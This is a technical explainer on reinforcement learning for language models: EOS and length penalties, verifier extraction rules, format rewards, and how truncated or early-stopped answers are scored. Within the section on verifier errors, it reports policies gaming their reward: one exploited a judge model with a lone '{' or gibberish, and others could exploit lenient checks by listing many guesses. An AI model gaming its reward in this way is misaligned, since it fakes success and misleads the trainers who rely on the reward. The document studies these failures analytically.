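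TRL, Hugging Face's training library, offers a variant. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation page for the library's PPO program, recommends "the 'EOS trick'" through an option named `missing_eos_penalty`. The name suggests the same rule, but the arithmetic is different. The option subtracts a fixed positive amount $m$ from the score of an answer without EOS and keeps the rest of that score:

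$$R = r(x,y) - m \quad \text{if EOS is missing}$$

The penalty is off by default, and the example commands set it to 1. The library's benchmark used that value, and a judge model preferred the PPO-trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The benchmark had no matching run without the penalty, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

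### When not finishing pays better

A fixed reward of −1 is a punishment only if finished answers score more than −1. Suppose that on some difficult prompt every finished answer scores −3. If the policy finishes with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$-3q - 1(1-q) = -1 - 2q$$

which is highest at $q = 0$. In a GRPO group with three finished answers at −3 and one unfinished answer at −1, the finished answers get an advantage of −0.58 each, and the unfinished one gets +1.73. Training then makes the policy less likely to finish, at least on prompts that resemble this one.

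Scores this low do occur. Huang and colleagues list several summaries of one Reddit post with the scores of their largest reward model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Applying both rules to these scores gives:

| Summary | Score | Reward with a fixed −1 | Reward with $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-trained model, finished | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Human reference, finished | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
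| Fine-tuned model, finished | −3.42 | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Base model, cut off mid-sentence | −6.72 | −1.00 | −7.72 |

The base model's text repeats itself and breaks off after "You're in a". With a fixed reward of −1, it would still score higher than both the fine-tuned model's finished summary and the human-written one. Subtracting a penalty instead ranks it last.

This need not ruin a training run. Once the policy finds finished summaries that score well above −1, as the PPO-trained model did with its score of 2.87, finishing becomes the better choice. The risk is greatest early in training and on prompts where good answers are rare.

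How often finished answers score below −1 depends on where the reward model's scale has its zero. The training loss contains only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. Huang and colleagues' reward models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters gave validation summaries average scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8. A score of −1 was therefore 3.1, 1.9 and 5.8 points below average, respectively.

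Normalising the scores gives −1 a more stable meaning. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the initial model, so a continuation with no full stop received the same reward as one that scored one standard deviation below average. In the example above, suppose the initial model's finished answers have a mean raw score of −3 and a standard deviation of 2. A raw score of −3 then becomes 0, which is one point above the fixed −1 for an unfinished answer. But a raw score of −6 becomes −1.5, which is still worse than not finishing. If the normalised scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the initial model's samples still fall below −1.

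Huang and colleagues instead shift the scores so that the reference summaries average 0. This also sets only the average, so on some prompts a finished answer can still score below the −1 given to unfinished ones, as the reference summary at −1.66 does. Either normalisation has to happen before the code inserts the −1. GRPO's own normalisation happens afterwards and only shifts and rescales the rewards within a group, so an unfinished answer that scored higher than a finished one still does.

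With a subtracted penalty, finishing gives a higher reward if the finished answer's score is higher than the unfinished answer's score minus $m$. If both texts score −3 and $m$ is 1, the unfinished one receives −4, one point less than the finished one. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the comparison, because it affects both sides equally. However, the unfinished answer's score is unreliable, because it comes from a token at which the reward model wasn't trained to give a score. If that score were −1.5, the reward after the penalty would be −2.5, which is still higher than the finished answer's −3. The mostly negative outputs before EOS make this less likely, as does a larger $m$. But a very large $m$ also teaches the policy to prefer a hasty finished answer to a better one that might reach the length limit. This trade-off matters more for long reasoning than for summaries of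 50 tokens.

### Which part of an answer a verifier reads

A verifier can score an answer that has no EOS token. For mathematics, the model is usually instructed to put its result in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags. A program extracts the marked text and compares it with the known result. This works even if the model kept writing afterwards, so whether the rest of the answer affects the score depends on the extraction rule.

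Take "What is 27 + 48?" again. Four plausible extraction rules give the same answers different rewards:

| Answer | First box | Last box | Any box | Number at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed 75, then EOS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boxed 75, then a paragraph of remarks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxed 65, then a correction to boxed 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boxed 75, then a change to boxed 65 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
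| "The answer is 75", without a box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the verifier reads the first box, nothing after that box can change the reward. Answers that stop there and answers that continue have the same average advantage, so the average update to the stopping probability at that point is zero. Training therefore encourages neither stopping nor continuing, unless another part of the reward penalizes length or the answer reaches the length limit.

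When the reward depends on the last boxed answer, training encourages the policy to check its work if checking corrects more errors than it introduces. For example, if the first answer is right 60% of the time and the answer after checking is right 70% of the time, checking raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.7. If checking lowers accuracy to 50%, the policy learns to stop at the first box.

Accepting any correct box is the most dangerous of these rules, because an extra guess can raise the reward but never lower it. A policy whose guesses are independent and right with probability 0.2 earns an average reward of 0.2 with one box and $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$ with five, so it would learn to list candidates until it ran out of tokens.

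A verifier that reads only the end of the answer encourages the model to stop after giving the result, because any further text can make it lose the reward. The scoring program in the experiments on mismatched stop tokens, which read only the last 300 characters, had a similar effect. Trainers can also require an EOS token, so that a correct answer counts only if the model has ended it. For agents, which act through tools over many turns, the verifier may check the state of a program or a file instead of text.

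### Rewards for the required format

The last row of the table shows a correct answer that earns nothing under three of the four rules because it has no box. Many trainers pay a small separate reward for the format so that the model learns to use it. Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, trained a model to pick the best of several responses to a question about an image. The model had to put its reasoning in tags and the letter of its choice in a box, and the reward was

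$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Each part is either 0 or 1, and a single formatting error sets the format part to 0. A well-formatted answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. A correct choice with a faulty tag scores 0.9 if the program can still find the letter. If the box is missing, the program has nothing to compare, so even a correct choice may score 0.

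GRPO, which Pi and colleagues used, can cancel the effect of a format weight as small as 0.1 because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one has the right format, the rewards are one 0.1 and seven zeros. The formatted answer then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get from a reward of 0 or 1. If all eight are correct and one has a faulty tag, that answer gets −2.65, as though it were the only wrong answer in the group. The weight matters only in groups where answers differ in both accuracy and format.

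Multiplying the two parts instead of adding them would reward only answers that are both correct and well formatted. The model would then learn nothing about the format from a group of wrong answers, so this rule suits a model that already follows the format most of the time.

### Correct answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

Even a correct, boxed answer can fail if the program checking it doesn't recognise it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on solutions to mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers. They typically missed answers written in a different form, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. The share of correct answers they recognised fell to 78% on one difficult set of problems, and it tended to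 be lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated results.

If four of eight answers are correct and the verifier marks one of them wrong, GRPO gives the other three correct answers an advantage of 1.29 and the missed one −0.77. The update then discourages the missed answer's sound reasoning along with the notation that caused the verifier's error.

To recover such answers, Huang and colleagues added a small language model that judged only the answers the rules had rejected. With both checks in place, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO. The trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

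They then fine-tuned the judging model, which made it better at recognising correct answers on a fixed test set. In training, however, the policy learned to exploit it by answering with a single opening brace, "{", or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, while the policy's scores from GPT-4o, based on a sample of 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, kept falling. The policy's benchmark accuracy peaked at 55.6%, barely higher than with the rules alone, and training eventually collapsed.

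The rules had already rejected these answers, so the weakness was in the judging model. But a combination that accepts an answer if either part does is only as strict as its more lenient part. Single symbols fooled the judging model in 23.6% of trials before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards. The policy did not visibly exploit the earlier version during training, possibly because it was too weak to find the trick. When Huang and colleagues used a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

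A fixed rule can have the same weakness if it checks too little. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table in the prompt. The true test checks all six pairs, but the imperfect verifier checks only the last. Random guessing would pass the imperfect check one time in four and the true test one time in 4,096. A policy can therefore earn the full reward by getting only the last pair right.

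*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage from rules that are too lenient, on tasks where a program can compute the true reward of every rollout. It compares training on the exact reward with training on seven deliberately weakened verifiers. One of these tolerates errors in extracting the answer, and another replaces the exact check with a proxy for sufficiency or recall. Recall measures how much of the required content an answer includes and ignores everything else, much like the rule that accepts any correct box. Policies trained on this proxy ended with a lower true reward than those trained on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

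## What to do with answers cut off at the length limit

An answer that reaches the length limit often stops before giving a result that the verifier can check. The trainer then has to give the unfinished text a reward or leave it out of the update. Some of these answers are stuck repeating the same text, while others are sound solutions a few hundred tokens short of the result. Researchers who train simulated robots met the same problem earlier, because their episodes also stop after a fixed number of steps.

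### Time limits in classical reinforcement learning

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two uses of a time limit. The limit can be part of the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. It can also be used only to help training, when trainers restart the simulation often to give the robot varied experience but want it to learn behaviour that would continue past the limit.

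If the length limit is part of the task, rewards after it don't count, and the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in a safe place, where it can stay for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. With a limit of ten steps, jumping on the last step earns 1, while jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that observes the time left can learn to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best to stay put and earn 0.

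The time left also determines how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car waits in a slow queue nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued.

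That last leap is a mistake if the limit only interrupts the task. In this case, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state to the rewards collected so far. With a limit of $L$ steps,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{L} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k + \gamma^{\,L+1-t}\, V(s_{L+1})$$

The final term is an estimate of the rewards that the agent would have received after the interruption. It is zero if the task itself has ended. Using an estimate in place of unobserved rewards is called bootstrapping. To do this in PPO, the code only has to keep the critic's value for the last state after a time-out instead of replacing it with zero. With this change, the one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

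Without the change, the critic receives contradictory targets. The same state is worth all its future rewards in one episode and nothing in another, because the second episode happened to reach the time limit there. When Pardo and colleagues compared agents on tasks with a genuine limit, these contradictory targets did the most harm at $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models. Standard PPO, which did not observe the time left, often diverged. Methods that learn from complete returns, as GRPO does, do not spread such errors from one state to the next, but they still cannot learn the well-timed jump unless the agent can tell how much time remains.

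### Which kind of limit a token limit is

Whether a token limit is part of the task depends on how people will use the model. If training and deployment both stop answers at 20,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer is useless to the user, the limit is part of the task. If trainers choose 8,000 tokens to save computation but users will allow 32,000, the limit only interrupts answers that the model could continue in deployment.

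Both situations can arise in a single project. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming. The first stage of reinforcement learning had a limit of 8,000 tokens, but the researchers tested the model with a limit of about 32,000. Only the last stages of training used the same limit as testing.

Let $v$ be the probability that a cut-off answer would have reached the correct result if the model could have continued to the deployment limit. With rewards of 1 and 0, the bootstrapping rule would add $v$. If the training limit and the deployment limit are the same, $v$ is 0 for every answer that has not yet stated a result.

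Unlike the agent in the jumping task, a language model has access to the elapsed length, at least in principle, because its state contains every token it has written. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is sufficient as long as the limit never varies. It isn't sufficient if the limit changes between stages of training, or between training and deployment, and the prompt doesn't include the new one. The mathematics prompt in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, for example, doesn't mention a limit. Without the limit in its prompt, a model has to use one pace for all budgets. If the prompt included the limit, the model could learn to give its best guess when only 200 tokens remained, much as the car overtakes when it is running out of time.

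### Four treatments and what they encourage

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, compare several treatments of cut-off answers in an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They pay +1 for a correct result and −1 otherwise. Suppose that, on this scale, GRPO samples four answers with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Two are correct, one is wrong, and one reaches the limit without a result but would have had a 75% chance of getting it right. The advantages depend on the treatment:

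| Treatment of the cut-off answer | Correct, 8,000 tokens | Correct, 18,432 tokens | Wrong, 8,000 tokens | Cut off at 20,480 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mask it | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Taper the reward near the limit | 1.15 | 0.73 | −0.52 | −1.36 |
| Add an estimated value | 0.76 | 0.76 | −1.68 | 0.15 |

Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong trains the model to maximise the probability of a correct result within the limit. This is the right objective if the limit is part of the task. Otherwise, it discourages sound reasoning for being long, as with the careful answer to "27 + 48" that ran out of tokens. Yu and colleagues suspected that this was confusing their model about which reasoning was valid.

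An alternative, overlong filtering, masks the cut-off answer so that none of its tokens contributes to the loss. This is equivalent to giving the answer an advantage of zero, so masking treats every cut-off answer as average, whether it was close to a solution or stuck in a loop.

Masking cut-off answers can make running out of tokens better for the policy than giving a wrong answer. Suppose half the answers in a group earn +1 and half earn −1, so that advantages equal rewards. Partway through an answer, the policy has not solved the problem. If it stops and guesses, it will be right 20% of the time, and if it continues, it will only use up the remaining tokens. Guessing has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the trainer scores cut-off answers as wrong, continuing has an advantage of −1, so training favours guessing. If the trainer masks them, continuing has an advantage of 0, so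 training favours continuing.

Masking also leaves open whether the cut-off answer's reward counts towards the group average. In the table, its −1 does count, even though the answer is masked. If the code excludes it, the other three advantages become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Their sum falls from +1 to 0, so the finished answers as a group no longer gain probability.

The taper, which Yu and colleagues call soft overlong punishment, reduces the reward gradually as an answer approaches the limit. They add this term to the reward for correctness:

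$$P(T) = \begin{cases} 0 & T \le 16{,}384 \\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - T}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & T > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the taper and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that ends on the last permitted token earns 0, and a cut-off answer without a result earns −1 − 1 = −2. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the middle line of the formula sets the penalty for a cut-off answer, and the last line never applies.

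Inside the taper, each additional 100 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.024. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so those tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 1.2 percentage points. The taper therefore gives slightly lower rewards to answers that finish near the limit, whereas under the other treatments an answer that finishes one token before the limit earns as much as a short one.

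When every answer in a group is wrong, the taper can cause training to reinforce a wrong answer because it is short. For example, four wrong answers with lengths of 10,000, 17,408, 18,432 and 20,480 tokens receive rewards of −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −2, and GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.18. The complete DAPO system avoids this because it discards prompts on which all answers are right or all are wrong.

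Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimated value when a limit only interrupts the episode. In the example, a 75% chance of success is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which gives the cut-off answer a small positive advantage. The estimate is hard to obtain. PPO's critic could supply it, but the critic that Chen and colleagues tested was barely more accurate than the group average. An estimate close to the group average gives the cut-off answer an advantage close to zero, which has nearly the same effect as masking the answer.

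Without a critic, a trainer could let the model continue each cut-off answer several times and average the results, but this would use up the tokens that the limit was meant to save. If the estimate were too high, the policy could earn credit by writing up to the token limit with text that only looks promising. Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping on grid worlds and simulated robots, where the critic can learn accurate values. DAPO, AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 and the other two language-model projects discussed below all train without a critic, and none of them tries bootstrapping.

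### What DAPO's results can show

Yu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems with whole-number answers. Each score is the average percentage correct over 32 attempts per problem. Starting from plain GRPO, they added one change at a time and kept the earlier ones:

| Change added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
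| Plain GRPO, cut-off answers penalized | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | 36 |
| Higher upper bound for clipping | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment (the taper) | 41 |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 42 |
| Only prompts with both right and wrong answers | 50 |

Overlong filtering brought the largest gain of any change except the last, and Yu and colleagues also found that it made training more stable. But they added the changes cumulatively, so each gain depends on which changes came before it. If filtering and the higher clipping bound both reduce the same instability, whichever is added first will account for most of the measured gain. The taper's 3-point gain was measured on a system that already had filtering and the higher bound, so it doesn't show how much the taper would have improved plain GRPO.

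It is also unclear what those 3 points mean, because *DAPO* does not state whether filtering stayed on after the taper was added. If filtering stayed on, cut-off answers still had no direct effect, and the taper applied only to answers that finished between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens. If filtering was turned off, the comparison is between ignoring cut-off answers and penalizing them heavily, with a penalty that grows as answers approach the limit. That would mean a penalty worked better than filtering once it was no longer abrupt.

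Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a 32-attempt average on AIME 2024 at 1.2 points. If the same figure holds for DAPO's larger model, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A gain of 6 points is well outside that range, but a gain of 3 is not clearly outside it. This estimate covers only the randomness of sampling answers at test time, not the variation between training runs, and the table has only one score for each configuration.

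### Filtering at short and long limits

Liu and colleagues directly compared training with and without filtering for AceReason-Nemotron 1.1. Its training on mathematics problems used successive limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each limit, they started both runs from the same model. In the runs without filtering, cut-off answers received a negative reward. They tested all the resulting models with a 32,000-token limit.

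At the 8,000-token limit, where about 30% of the answers ran over at first, filtering clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost nil at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering did better. Liu and colleagues compared the two final models on two years of AIME and on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and repeated the comparison with twice as many tokens:

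| Test | 32,000 tokens, filtered | 32,000 tokens, unfiltered | 64,000 tokens, filtered | 64,000 tokens, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Their explanation is that penalizing cut-off answers taught the model to reason more concisely and so finish within its token budget. The mathematics results fit this. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, conciseness matters less, and the gap on AIME shrinks from 1.2 points in both years to 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. On LiveCodeBench v6, however, the gap stays at about 3 points, so conciseness may not be the whole explanation.

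The advantage on AIME 2024 is small compared with the noise. Liu and colleagues averaged over 64 attempts, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each score and about 1 point for a difference. All eight comparisons favour the unfiltered model, but they are not independent because they come from the same two training runs. Both runs started from a model already trained with filtering for three stages. The result therefore supports switching filtering off late in training, but does not show how a model would perform if trained without it from the start.

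Liu and colleagues note two disagreements with earlier projects. The Skywork-OR1 team saw no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens, the limit at which AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 gained most. The DeepCoder team concluded that filtering helps a model use a longer limit at test time, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments the model trained without filtering stayed ahead even with 64,000 tokens.

### What cut-off answers contain

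Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that the benefit of filtering depends on the limit. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison of training techniques led by Alibaba, they trained the base and chat versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering gave substantial gains at 8,000 tokens and much smaller ones at 20,000.

They also examined the cut-off answers, using a rule that searches backward from the end of the text for repeated passages. With a 20,000-token limit, many of the cut-off answers were repeating themselves and would probably never have finished. With an 8,000-token limit, more of them were extended reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. Filtering out cut-off answers therefore protects useful reasoning from a false penalty at the short limit, but at the long limit it mostly discards answers that should have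 been penalized.

Some cut-off answers were correct. Weaker models would solve a problem, state the result and then write aimlessly until they reached the limit, and the verifier still gave them a reward of 1. Rewarding such answers teaches a model not to stop. In the toy model with a constant stopping probability of 0.001, a cut-off answer of 8,000 tokens with an advantage of +1 contributes −8 to the update of the EOS logit. A correct answer that ends after 500 tokens contributes +0.5, so it takes sixteen of these to offset one cut-off answer.

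When Liu and colleagues trained the chat version without filtering, repetitive answers made up a growing share of those that reached the limit. With filtering, their share dropped and stayed low. The researchers suggest that the model had become better at telling finished answers from truncated ones. A simpler contributing cause is that filtering stops rewarding correct answers that never end. Scoring every cut-off answer as wrong would also remove that reward.

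The measure is the share of cut-off answers that are repetitive, so it would also fall if the model produced just as many repetitive answers but a larger number of sensible ones that ran out of room. This may have happened at the longest limit, where models trained with filtering wrote longer answers than those trained without it.

At 8,000 tokens, filtering instead made answers shorter. Filtering can lengthen or shorten answers because failed cut-off answers raise the probability of stopping and correct ones lower it. The effect of ignoring both depends on which kind is more common.

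### Masking only some of the answers

Since cut-off answers differ so much, a trainer might mask only those that look worth protecting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, do this in MicroCoder-GRPO, a method for training models to write programs. They multiply an answer's advantage by zero only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it has reached the length limit;
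- it is either correct or incomplete, as opposed to finished and wrong;
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them;
- a random draw selects it, with probability $\rho$.

Their formula still includes a masked answer's reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. An answer that fails any of the conditions keeps its ordinary advantage, so a detected loop is still penalized. With $\rho = 0.3$, 70% of the promising unfinished answers also keep their ordinary advantage. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't reliably prevent a penalty for failure, but the average penalty for long, unfinished reasoning is lower than it would be without a mask.

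Read literally, the test for repetition catches an exact loop only if the loop's length divides 128, such as 32 or 64 tokens. If a 50-token passage repeats exactly, going back 128 tokens lands 28 tokens away from the matching place in the passage, so the two blocks differ and the test misses the loop. Many loops would therefore still qualify for the mask.

Li and colleagues compared no masking, full masking and conditional masking at several rates. More masking made answers grow faster, settle closer to the length limit and vary less. A rate of 30% produced growth about as fast as full masking. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell. At lower rates, accuracy took longer to peak but peaked higher, and conditional masking ended with better accuracy than either full masking or no masking.

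A change in the cut-off answers during training could explain the early rise and later fall. At the start, many of them may be good attempts that need more room. Masking removes the penalty for running over, so the policy has less incentive to finish, and a growing share of the cut-off answers may be ones that would fail even with more room. Li and colleagues don't measure this, so it remains a conjecture.

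Their benchmark results are harder to attribute to the mask. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and tested it on LiveCodeBench:

| Method | Tested with 4,000 tokens | Tested with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| DAPO baseline | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| MicroCoder-GRPO | 23.3% | 24.0% |

Only the model trained with the conditional mask benefited from the additional tokens, as one would expect if the mask had preserved its ability to write past the training limit. But MicroCoder-GRPO also sets the sampling temperature according to how varied the model's answers are. The DAPO baseline, which Li and colleagues describe only as having no KL penalty and a higher clipping bound, does not do this, so the gap of about 3 points reflects both changes.

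### Why the findings differ

The probability $v$ accounts for much of the disagreement. Use rewards of 1 and 0, and let $b$ be the average reward in the group. Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong values it at 0, while masking in effect values it at $b$. Its true value is $v$, so masking is the more accurate of the two if

$$v > \frac{b}{2}$$

For example, if half of the group's answers are correct, masking a cut-off answer is more accurate than marking it wrong when the answer would have had more than a 25% chance of success.

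In AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, $v$ was probably high at the 8,000-token limit, with many cut-off answers likely to have succeeded given more room. The training problems were fairly easy, since the much larger model DeepSeek-R1 usually solved them in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the tests allowed 32,000. In the last stage, the training limit matched the main test limit, so an answer that ran over without a result had failed by the test's standard. Its $v$ was 0, and the penalty was accurate. Doubling the limit at test time makes $v$ positive again, which fits the narrower gap on AIME. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, $v$ was also low at 20,000 tokens, but because many of the answers were loops that would have failed at any limit.

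The number of cut-off answers matters as well. If 30% of rollouts run over and half of those would have been correct, scoring them as wrong mislabels 15% of all rollouts. If 3% run over and one in ten of those would have been correct, it mislabels only 0.3%, so changing how cut-off answers are treated can't make much difference. This may be why the gains from filtering fade as limits grow, even before $v$ reaches zero.

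The studies also compare filtering with different alternatives. Without filtering, DAPO and AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 penalize cut-off answers, while *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* can give the full reward to a cut-off answer that contains the correct result. Filtering therefore removes false penalties in all three projects, but in *Part I* it also removes rewards for failing to stop. The effect of filtering measured there combines both changes in unknown proportions.

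Trainers can estimate $v$ for their own model by letting it continue a sample of cut-off answers up to the deployment limit and measuring what fraction end correctly. The threshold varies with the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose $v$ is 0.1. On a prompt where one answer in ten succeeds, the threshold is 0.05, so masking is more accurate. On a prompt where eight in ten succeed, the threshold is 0.4, so scoring the answer as wrong is more accurate. Trainers also need to repeat the estimate during training, because how they treat cut-off answers changes which answers run over the limit.

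## Episodes that the training system ends early or splits

Trainers also cut answers short to save time. In the usual synchronous set-up, an update cannot start until every answer in the batch has finished, so the longest answer determines how long generation takes. Suppose 511 of the 512 answers in a batch end within 4,000 tokens and the last one runs to 32,000. If every token takes the same time, generation lasts eight times as long as it would without that one answer, and most of the hardware is idle for seven eighths of that time.

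*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys measurements by several groups, who found that generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of the time in each training step. In the paper's own test, it took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. Some remedies only distribute the work better across machines. The methods below change where an episode ends or which version of the policy generates it, so they can also change what the model learns.

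### Raising the limit in stages

The simplest method is to start with a short length limit and raise it later. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, used limits of 8,000, 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. According to Gholipour and colleagues, training took about 3,800 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 at the full limit throughout, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Because the larger figure is an estimate, the comparison can't show whether training at the full limit throughout would have produced a better model.

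Here the trainers fix the ending in advance, and a cut-off answer gets whatever penalty, mask or taper they have chosen. If they score it as it stands, a stage with limit $L$ maximises

$$J_L = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{\le L})\right]$$

which is the average reward for the first $L$ tokens. The update can be an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J_L$ and still be biased for the objective at the final limit.

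For example, suppose a model can use a short method that takes 6,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, or a thorough one that takes 12,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0, so training favours the short method. With a limit of 16,000, they are 0.4 and 0.6, and training should favour the thorough one. But if the first stage, with the 8,000-token limit, has reduced the probability of the thorough method to 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will include it. The policy can recover from the early bias only if it still sometimes samples long solutions. This is a further reason to mask cut-off answers in the early stages, as the AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 project did.

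### Pausing an answer and continuing it later

Partial rollouts limit how much of an answer the system generates in one training step, but the full answer can be longer. The training of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, used this method. When an answer reached the limit for one step, the system stored it and continued it in a later step, after the policy had changed. Gholipour and colleagues credit this with making reinforcement learning practical at a context length of 128,000 tokens.

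A paused answer is still one episode, and it receives its final reward only when it ends, as any other answer does. The bias arises because older versions of the policy wrote the earlier segments. Trainers can leave those segments out of the loss, as Kimi k1.5's method allows, but then the reward trains only the last part of the answer, so the update does not penalize a decisive mistake in the first segment.

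Leaving out old segments can also reverse the effect on stopping. In the toy model with a constant stopping probability $p$, a finished answer contributes $A(1 - pT)$ to the update of the EOS logit. With $p = 0.0001$, a correct answer of 24,000 tokens and an advantage of +1 contributes −1.4, which makes stopping less likely. If only its last 8,000 tokens count, it contributes +0.2. The contribution of a failed answer of the same length, with an advantage of −1, changes from +1.4 to −0.2, so it no longer makes stopping more likely.

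The alternative is to keep the old segments and weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. This avoids the extreme values that a single ratio for the whole segment can take. If the ratio is 0.999 at each of 8,000 tokens, the whole segment is only 0.0003 times as likely under the current policy as under the old one. But per-token weights don't correct for the old policy's choice of the preceding text, so trainers also limit how old a segment may be.

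A related method, APRIL, starts more answers than a step needs, pauses generation once enough have finished, and carries the unfinished ones into later steps. The reported throughput gain is 22.5%, and 44% in the best case. Short answers finish first, so the earliest updates contain too many of them. Long answers enter later updates, and parts of them come from an outdated policy.

### Stopping answers that seem to have failed

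An answer can go wrong early and continue for thousands of tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, modify PPO to detect such answers while the policy is still writing them. At each position, their program compares the sampled token with the token that the policy considered most likely:

$$g_t = \max_v \log \pi(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

They call this gap the regret. It is zero if the policy samples its most likely token, and $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, if that token had a probability of 0.6 and the sampled one had 0.1. The program subtracts the average regret of earlier batches, divides by the standard deviation and clips extreme values. It then smooths the result, $\tilde g_t$, along the answer, starting from $z_0 = 0$:

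$$z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1} + 0.1\,\tilde g_t$$

The answer stops as soon as

$$z_t > \kappa \cdot \max\big(V(s_t),\, 0.2\big)$$

where $V(s_t)$ comes from the critic and $\kappa$ is a multiplier that starts at 7. If $\kappa$ has fallen to 2, an answer with an estimated value of 0.8 stops when $z_t$ exceeds 1.6, while one with a value of 0.2 or less stops at 0.4. A controller adjusts $\kappa$ so that about 25% of answers stop early. The stopping rule stays off at the start, for up to 10% of training, because an untrained critic would set meaningless thresholds.

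ESPO gives a stopped answer a reward of −1 at its last token and adds no estimated value for the missing remainder. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding such an estimate (bootstrapping) when an episode is interrupted, but ESPO treats the stop as a failure. If the critic's value was 0.3, its error at that point is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, and PPO passes this error back to the tokens before the stop.

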